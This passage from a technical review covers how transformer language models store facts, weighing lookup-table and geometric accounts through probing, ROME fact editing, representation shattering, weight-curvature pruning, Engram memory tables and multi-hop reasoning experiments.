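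The dataset had 47 relations, including facts, common knowledge, grammar and social biases. For 48% of them, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For some relations, linear methods worked poorly. No linear method matched GPT-J on more than 6% of the company chief executives that GPT-J identified correctly. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that superficially similar facts may be stored and retrieved in very different ways.

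The formula worked much less well on the subject's original token embedding, so the early layers evidently add information about Miles Davis before the later ones use it. If an MLP layer looks up "trumpet" and adds its vector to the one for Miles Davis, a linear map can extract the answer from the sum. A structured vector in the middle of the network is therefore compatible with a lookup table in the layers below it.

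Ravfogel and colleagues ran a larger test, motivated by their theory that a subject's vector can hold the answers for R relations and N subjects in about R log N dimensions. They used five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 4,610 subjects (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages) and 42 relations. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's internal vector into the vector for the first token of the answer. They then tested the probe on unseen subjects, ranking every token in the vocabulary.

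At the best layer, the right token came first for 58% to 66% of the facts about people, depending on the model, and for 33% to 46% of those about films. Claude had compiled this dataset, so the researchers repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia text with database entries, using only facts that each model knew. The right token came first in 53% to 55% of cases, whereas always giving the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18%.

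This baseline is too weak to show that the vectors hold each fact separately. A probe trained on other people can learn that a person with an Italian name probably speaks Italian. Accuracy on T-REx was consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 86% for languages spoken but only 35% for place of birth, which has many more possible answers and is harder to guess. The experiment with random facts prevented this kind of guessing. Barenholtz's static embeddings would also be a useful comparison.

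A smaller experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues comes closer to showing where real facts are stored. They trained a one-layer transformer with 7.3 million parameters on sentences that expressed the same facts until it recalled 99.4% of them. Linear probes recovered the right answer in 71% of held-out cases from the token embeddings, but in only 52% from the vectors after the layer. When they gave every person, place or other entity a single token, the probes' accuracy rose above 97%. A single token contains no spelling clues, so training must have put the information in the embedding. Some of it could still follow from other facts about the same entity, as a person's language often follows from their country of birth.

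In the large models, by contrast, the token embeddings contain some information about the answers, but the probes performed best deep in the network, at about three quarters of its depth on T-REx. This result is equally consistent with Ravfogel and colleagues' suggestion that the geometry of real models forms in later layers and with a series of lookups.

### Present or used

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which month comes five months after November. They concluded that the models use the circles to compute the answer. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 also used circles to compute its answers.

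Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. When asked what month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving August halfway round the calendar.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal vector at layer 18 from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that carries the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. Copying in the other direction worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never output a month. For example, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14 or sometimes 114. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October,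 the copied part still contained the correct sum 63% of the time.

The timing also counts against the calendar circle. The result is present at the last position of the prompt from layer 18, but the circle of months becomes clear there only at layers 22 to 25.

The model still uses circles to do the arithmetic, but these circles represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, a number's position corresponds to its last digit. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues traced the computation to 28 MLP units, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

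The results of both sets of experiments could be correct. Moving August to another point on its circle changes which month the model starts from, and that would change the answer whether the model adds on the calendar or in ordinary numbers. The newer experiments distinguish between the two methods, so they are better evidence about how the model calculates. But they cover only one model and only questions that count forwards, and how the model gets from 14 to February is still unknown.

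Other evidence suggests that geometry does shape behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft and colleagues moved a model's internal vector along a curve fitted through its representations of the seven days of the week. The model's predictions changed smoothly, and the distance moved along the curve matched the size of the change in output. They describe this as a causal link between representation and behaviour.

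How smoothly the output changes depends on the layer where the vector is moved. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at a late layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the vector at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the output changed in seven steps, barely moving near each day and changing rapidly between days.

If the circle represented continuous time, points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times such as Monday evening. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences ending in phrases like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday's vector halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector equally far in a separate direction, which distinguishes late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The days also stayed in seven clusters across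 nearly 33,000 web page excerpts after the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding text.

In this model, the vectors for the days of the week do form a circle in the right order, but they behave like seven separate entries whose positions also show which days are neighbours. A lookup table could use such vectors as keys, so the circle doesn't rule out that the model looks up facts about each day separately.

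## Locating and changing stored facts

Researchers have also tried to find and change facts in the weights themselves. Most of the evidence that language models store facts in lookup tables comes from this work.

### Keys and values in the MLP layers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum:

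MLP(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ, with one term for every hidden unit i

The key kᵢ is the unit's row in the first weight matrix, and the value vᵢ is its row in the second. If the nonlinear step f is a ReLU, a unit adds its value to the output only when its key matches the input x.

The formula holds for every MLP layer, whatever it has learned, so the evidence has to come from the trained keys and values. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They sampled 160 units and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. Human experts recognised at least one pattern for every unit. For example, a unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word of the unit's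 strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

Most of these patterns are much broader than a single fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single unit. If the layer is a lookup table, its output usually blends hundreds of entries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the view that single units are meaningful, though they need not store facts.

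### Tracing a fact through the network

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model in three ways on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
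2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one position.

If restoring a vector raises the probability of "Seattle", that vector carries information the model needs. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where this information is.

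Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers had little effect if the MLP layers above it stayed corrupted. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

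### Rewriting one fact

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues changed a model's stored facts by editing a single MLP layer. They treated the layer's second matrix, W, as a linear lookup memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can change the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris in three steps.

1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and average the hidden-layer activations at the name's last token. The result is k\*.
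2. Find the value. They use gradient descent to search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to protect what else it knows about the subject.
3. Write the pair into the matrix with one outer product:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

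The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the layer's keys usually take. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. If C were the identity matrix and k\* had length 1, the change would be (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ. This subtracts the old value and adds the new one, as the lookup edit did when A changed places in the ring of six. C⁻¹ weakens the change along directions that many other keys share.

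The researchers tested ROME on thousands of false statements. The table shows how often, in GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one, and how often the true answer remained more likely than the new one for similar subjects. Fine-tuning here means ordinary gradient descent on the new statement at one layer.

| | New answer preferred | Same, with rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
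|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not start describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer about which landmark Seattle is known for. A lookup table keyed by subject would behave this way, whereas the simplest geometric memory gives a pair the same score in both directions.

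ROME's success shows that an MLP layer can work as a lookup table, but it is weaker evidence that the original fact was stored in one. A strong enough new entry could override an answer that the model would otherwise have computed from a geometric structure. The MLPs that Garcia and colleagues built by formula have the same limitation as evidence.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the whole path from a subject's name to the answer. They gave GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and stopped the last position from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The probability fell by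 35% to 45% when they blocked the rest of the prompt, at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation (here, "is owned by") before it receives information about the subject.

By that stage, the subject's vector contains much more than its name. The researchers converted the vector at the name's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top 50 tokens with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%, whereas the average of the name's token embeddings reached only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the related tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When the researchers switched off parts of the network, they found that the early MLP layers supplied most of the added information. Attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the answer in about 70% of cases, often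 using links between subjects and attributes stored in their own weights.

The enriched vector resembles attribute superposition, but the network assembles it from weights in the layers below. This makes it more likely that the probes of Ravfogel and colleagues detected the result of a series of lookups. The attention heads also store links, so the MLP layers may not be the only place where the model stores facts.

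### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a fact were a single entry in one layer, editing that layer should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually make their changes, but the edits still worked. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and most other layers showed almost no correlation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

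These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the whole reason. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

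Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still regard causal tracing as a good way to find where the model carries a fact while reading a prompt. They object to treating a successful edit as proof of where the fact was stored, and the same objection applies to treating it as proof of how the fact was stored.

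Editing methods still rely on the lookup view. *MuEdit* (2026), for example, describes an edit as giving one key a new value while preserving unrelated pairs.

### How far an edit should spread

The side effects of an edit are better evidence of how a network stores facts than whether the edit succeeds. As in the ring of six, editing one fact should leave the others unchanged if the network uses a lookup with perpendicular keys, but should change other facts too if it stores them in a geometry.

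The difference is less clear when keys overlap. Under ROME's formula, an edit changes the output for any other key k by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹k\* and k. If C is the identity and both keys have length 1, a key whose dot product with k\* is 0.3 receives 30% of the change made to the output for k\*. *TANSAR* (2026), a study of lookup memories whose keys reflect meaning, notes that these overlaps help a memory recognise rephrased questions but cause collateral damage when an entry is deleted.

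The pattern of damage to other facts is therefore better evidence that a model stores facts geometrically than the damage alone, which is not enough to show it. An edit to a crowded lookup should damage facts whose keys resemble the edited one, whatever those facts are about, while an edit to a geometry should mainly damage facts about the entity that moved and entities whose positions are tied to it.

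### Editing facts on a ring

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, edited a network that had learned facts about rings. They arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. For each ring, eight relations named the entity one to four places away in either direction, giving 24 relations and 49,152 facts in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random routes through these facts, leaving out some that the reverse relation implied.

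The network recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts on each ring, and it did about as well on the missing facts. Its internal vectors also formed rings, but only after it had processed the relation. Nishi and colleagues plotted these vectors with Isomap, which measures distance through chains of near neighbours. The network's accuracy on the missing facts is stronger evidence of global structure than the Isomap plot.

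These facts are not atomic, because an entity's neighbour two places away follows from two one-place steps. The network had only 24 dimensions, which for a standard design means at most about 114,000 weights. Storing each fact separately would take about 540,000 bits, or at least 4.7 bits per weight, more than double the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Storing only the three orders would take about 59,000 bits. Limited capacity therefore favours compact structure in this network, as it could not for a memorised ring of single links.

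Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one to four places away from it. They measured the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after the edit, and called the distortion "representation shattering". The table shows the effect on a ring that they neither targeted nor tried to protect when editing, for ROME and for PMET, the least damaging of the four methods they tested.

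| Places between old and new answer | Accuracy lost with ROME (points) | Distortion with ROME | Accuracy lost with PMET (points) | Distortion with PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 21.9 | 43.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 26.5 | 44.3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 28.7 | 52.7 | 6.3 |

A single edit could destroy most of what the network knew. Nishi and colleagues report that distortion grows with the distance of the edit under all four methods, mostly between one place and two. With PMET, it levels off beyond two places.

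With the editing method ROME, even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among these corrections, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues think the distortion causes the errors but do not claim to have proved it. A large change to the weights could instead cause both.

A purely geometric explanation does not easily account for the losses on other rings. The three orders are independent, so moving an entity on one ring should mainly affect answers about that ring. Yet with ROME, edits of four places lowered the score on the edited ring by 77.9 points, exactly as much as on the untouched one. A lookup with overlapping keys explains this better. In the standard design, the edited layer has 96 hidden units for all 49,152 questions, so its keys must overlap heavily.

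The geometry probably explains why distance matters. If the vectors for the answers lie in ring order, a more distant answer requires a larger change to the layer's output, and overlapping keys then spread that change to other facts. Nishi and colleagues also combine the two accounts. They accept that MLP layers store facts as pairs of keys and values, and argue that the damage occurs because unrelated facts share the same dimensions.

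They found similar but weaker effects in pretrained models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they made 36 false edits to the order of the months, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August. Edits with larger errors distorted the circle of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test more. The circle in Mamba 2.8B also became more distorted. In GPT-2 XL, they moved 25 European cities to other countries. Choosing the country furthest away in the model's vectors caused only about 15% more distortion than choosing the nearest. The months are also an unusually favourable case because text about them is so redundant.

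### Removing rarely shared weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed many weight components at once instead of editing single facts. They sorted the components by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a component changes. A memorised passage may depend heavily on a particular component, but different passages depend on different ones. These components therefore have low average curvature over a large amount of text, while components that many inputs share have high average curvature.

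The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. For each MLP matrix, they recorded the inputs and the gradients at the outputs, and found the leading directions of each. The outer product of an input direction and an output direction gives one component of the matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two directions' strengths. In two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

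The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the change, and 3.4% afterwards. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text. The model retained its other abilities to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
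| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

Recalling facts falls between recitation and reasoning on average, but results vary widely between relations. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. Merullo and colleagues had ranked the relations by how readily models learn a linear map for them, which roughly follows how often the facts appear in text. Linear maps also did badly on chief executives in the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues. Both results would make sense if models represent common relations through shared structure and store rare ones as separate entries.

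But low curvature does not always mean lookup storage, as arithmetic shows. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers using circles, a compact geometry. Yet when Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature, or flat, components of OLMo-2, arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. Their method sorts weights by how many inputs use them, so circles used only for addition could look as flat as a memorised fact about one chief executive. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat components may contain precise structure instead of memorised material.

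They also tested an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. This case is clearer because the network could only memorise these labels. After they removed flat components, the network gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true label. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorised labels were therefore stored in largely separate weights from the general patterns, but this does not show how the labels were arranged within those weights.

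### Giving a model a table

Another approach is to build a lookup table into a model and see what changes. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, by researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University, does this with a table called Engram. At two of the model's layers, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into positions in the table. The model fetches the vectors stored there, scales them by how well they fit the context, and adds them to its internal vector.

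The researchers compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same number of active parameters per token, and were trained on the same text. Both contained many alternative MLP layers, called experts, and used only a few for each token. One model had 72 experts, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
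| TriviaQA (fact recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (fact recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge and reasoning) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The table helped more with reasoning than with these tests of fact recall. The researchers think this is because an ordinary model uses its early layers to assemble familiar names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the table frees those layers for other work. In support of this, vectors at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

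When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. This is plausible for that model, but as the researchers partly acknowledge, switching off a part that later layers depend on can do more damage than just losing its contents.

We can learn much less about ordinary models from the Engram comparison. The model without a table answered almost as many TriviaQA questions, so it had stored a similar number of facts elsewhere, but the comparison doesn't show in what form. Even in Engram, only the table positions are arbitrary, and training could still arrange the vectors stored there geometrically.

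An explicit table makes changes easier to trace. *EngramEdit* (2026) revised facts by updating entries in such a table. Disabling the updates linked to a given fact, on average fewer than five out of 9,253, caused 89% of the prompts that had produced the revised answer to stop producing it. Disabling all the updates had almost the same effect. In this model, which was designed to have a lookup table, the revised facts were therefore about as local as a lookup predicts.

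A local edit can still affect other answers if the network reads the changed entry again when it combines facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) compared several designs and found that edits carried through to answers that combine facts when the network had a memory with entries it could address directly.

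## Answering questions that need several stored facts

The question "Who is the mother of the author of this book?" requires two facts, who wrote the book and who that person's mother is. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, and they call the author, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. A model that can write out its steps can name the author first and then retrieve the mother's name. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine the facts internally, and how well it does this depends partly on how it stores them.

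A network with a lookup memory must do one lookup per hop. The second lookup uses the bridge entity returned by the first as its key, so the two must happen in order. In a transformer, the first lookup therefore happens in lower layers and the second in higher ones. Each extra hop takes up more layers and adds another chance of error.

A global geometry can shorten the process. On the circle of six, moving one seat along turns a position by 60°, so moving three seats turns it by 180°. A network could learn the longer move as a single turn, without working out who sits in between. This works only if the relation moves every entity in the same way, which "one seat along" does but "mother of" and the relations in a set of random facts do not.

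Attribute superposition doesn't offer this shortcut, because Ada's embedding encodes who her tutor is but not who her tutor's landlord is. Success on long chains could therefore be evidence of global geometry, as it was for the path-star graphs, but we can't tell from failure whether a model uses a lookup or attribute superposition.

### Two-hop answers after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer on a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities at random, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. The training data contained all of these facts and 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The researchers kept 2,000 of the atomic facts out of these questions, so the network saw those facts only on their own.

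After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%, even when the questions used familiar combinations of entities and relations from the other 38,000 facts. Its accuracy on these questions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, which is another case of grokking. On questions built from the 2,000 isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

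Wang and colleagues traced the cause by copying internal vectors from one question to another. Early in training, the network had mostly memorised each two-hop answer separately. Later, its first five layers looked up the bridge entity, and the layers above used that entity to look up the answer. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact that served as a second hop. The isolated facts were never second hops during training, so nothing led the network to store them in the upper layers.

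The change saves space overall, which fits the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. Memorising everything takes 313,600 entries, while two copies of every atomic fact take at most 80,000. The saving comes entirely from the two-hop answers, which follow from the atomic facts. The atomic facts take up more room than before, because the network stores many of them twice. The theory also fits the finding that the network generalised sooner with a higher ratio of two-hop questions to atomic facts, but not with more data at the same ratio. At a ratio of 18 to 1, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data.

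The two-stage mechanism may not require long training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that the mechanism and late generalisation (grokking) can each occur without the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment and separated the two hops. The network eventually learned to answer when only the first fact had been isolated in training, but it stayed near chance when the second had been isolated. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop examples, yet it substantially improved accuracy on the questions the network had failed. The result supports the view that the upper layers lacked a usable version of these facts.

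These networks behave as if they contained two lookup tables at different depths. But the facts in the data were random, so no relation between them was regular enough that a network could use a global geometry to skip the bridge entity.

The same failure occurs in English. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people, along with all their friends and enemies, appeared only in ordinary biographies. For this group, after training on single facts, a model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

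Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding training text about the remaining people, eight of which included two-hop examples. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people who had appeared in such examples but not in the later question-answering training. Accuracy for the isolated group stayed at 1% or 2% in every case. Examples that always named the bridge entity helped the exposed group only when combined with examples that left it out. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer two-hop questions about people only if its pretraining data included them in two-hop examples. The evidence is strong for ordinary transformers of this size, but the conclusion does not hold for every design.

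### Running the same layers again

If the upper layers lack the necessary facts, the network could go back to the lower layers. A looped transformer does this by sending its vectors through the same stack of layers several times, so the second loop can use the same memory as the first.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on a random network of facts of the same size, with the same proportion of isolated facts. A four-layer transformer that ran its layers once failed completely on questions about isolated facts. When it ran them twice, it learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the data, and when it ran them four times, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, still failed, so the benefit came from reusing the layers and not just from the extra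 computation.

Zhang and colleagues found the same benefit when they made the top four layers of their network share weights with the bottom four. They also tested natural-language questions built from Wikidata.

| Facts that training never combined with others | Looped, symbols | Looped, natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Second only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
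| Both | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Loops also help with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on questions that gradually grew longer. A network trained with eight loops learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, and it could handle up to 24 hops with more loops at test time. Without the extra loops, it struggled with questions longer than those in its training data. We would expect this if the network repeatedly looks up facts, since a memory that made distant relations readable at once would not need more loops for longer chains. Too many loops made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

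Fu, Guo and colleagues (*DiscoLoop*, 2026) ran a harder test using two sets of facts that shared relations but no entities. Each set had 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data included every individual fact from both sets, but two-hop questions from only the first. A looped transformer then correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second.

After the first loop, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both sets, so the score of 8.3% was not caused by a failure to find that entity. The problem was the form of the vector it passed to the second loop. In the second set, this vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with the bridge entity's own embedding. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two in roughly equal parts, accuracy rose to almost 100% on both sets, with no further training.

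The network clearly failed here because it could not read its memory properly, which shows why a wrong multi-hop answer is weak evidence about how facts are stored. The repair is consistent with both accounts of storage. In a lookup, the embedding is the key, and a distorted key retrieves the wrong entry. In attribute superposition, the bridge entity's embedding contains the second fact, so the network needs that embedding to answer. Repeating the experiment with frozen embeddings would help distinguish the two accounts.

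Fu and colleagues built the repair into a new design, DiscoLoop, which adds an embedding of the network's current best guess after each loop. This is like writing down the bridge entity and reading it back, but within the network. DiscoLoop answered nearly all the questions about both sets of symbols. When the researchers expressed the facts in English, it answered about 95% of the questions about the second set.

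### Comparisons in place of chains

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when the network had to compare two facts. They gave 1,000 entities random values from 1 to 20 for attributes such as age, then asked the network which of two entities had the higher value for a given attribute. The network again needed very long training, but it then succeeded even with facts that no training comparison had used. The lower layers can retrieve both values at the same time because neither depends on the other, so the network needs only one copy of each fact.

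In a harder version, the training data for each attribute left out some entities' values and included only comparisons between these entities and others whose values it gave. The network then had to compare two of the entities with missing values. Working this out step by step would require finding two suitable entities to link them, and each entity in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average. The network got 99.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had also inferred most of the missing values.

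Of the results in these studies, this one most resembles a global geometry. The comparisons place every entity on a scale, so the network can compare any two positions without searching for a chain of comparisons between them. However, training could have stored each inferred value as an ordinary entry in a lookup table. The experiment shows that the network combined facts during training, but not how it stored the results. The data was also highly redundant, unlike atomic facts, because it included many comparisons for each entity.

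### Real facts in language models

Language models have long had trouble combining facts that they can recall separately. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, and increasing model size did not reliably close it.

Later findings were mixed, partly because a model can get the right answer without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" probably appear together in many documents, so a model could guess the answer without knowing her year of birth. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

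Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other real. One possible reason is that ordinary text had already used the real facts in many combinations. The training data had done the same for the facts in the successful cases of the experiments with random facts.

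In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent comparison of facts in the weights and facts in the prompt. They tested 15 open models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and switched off written reasoning. Their main questions follow chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They removed chains in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked. When testing a model's memory, they used only chains in which the model knew every fact.

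The researchers report detailed results on these questions for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. On two-hop questions, the models were always correct when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% of the time from memory. On questions with four or more hops, they got at most 12% right from memory. When the facts were in the prompt, the researchers gave the entities invented names and added 16 decoy chains. The models still got at least 94% of three-hop questions right, but only 4% to 29% of six-hop questions.

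Accuracy from memory falls faster than it would if each extra hop had the same chance of failing. In that case, a model that gets 64% of two-hop questions right would get about 26% of four-hop questions right, more than twice the best observed score. The faster fall is consistent with the model running out of suitable layers as it looks up one fact after another. When the facts are in the prompt, this problem probably takes more hops to appear, because attention can search the same text at any layer, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers.

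But composing facts is also a separate skill. A November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, on a two-hop question about years of birth. The prompt contained all the facts and was only seven short sentences long, yet no model reliably did better than guessing. In the graph part of *ImplicitHop*, the three large models could almost always name a neighbour of a given node from a list of links, but they named a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Neither task uses facts stored in weights, so these failures are not evidence about how models store facts.

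### Longer chains in the newest models

Some closed models do better from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that combine unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year numbered 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most likely answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 10% and 4% for the much older GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

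The Gemini scores come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300 as meaningless filler. Without the filler, the model scored 46% and 18%. The numbers add no facts or layers, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Part of the failure on the plain prompts therefore came from too little computation rather than missing knowledge.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle still longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts that demanded an immediate answer. Several prompts made one puzzle longer by replacing a name with a description. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number.

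| How the prompt identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

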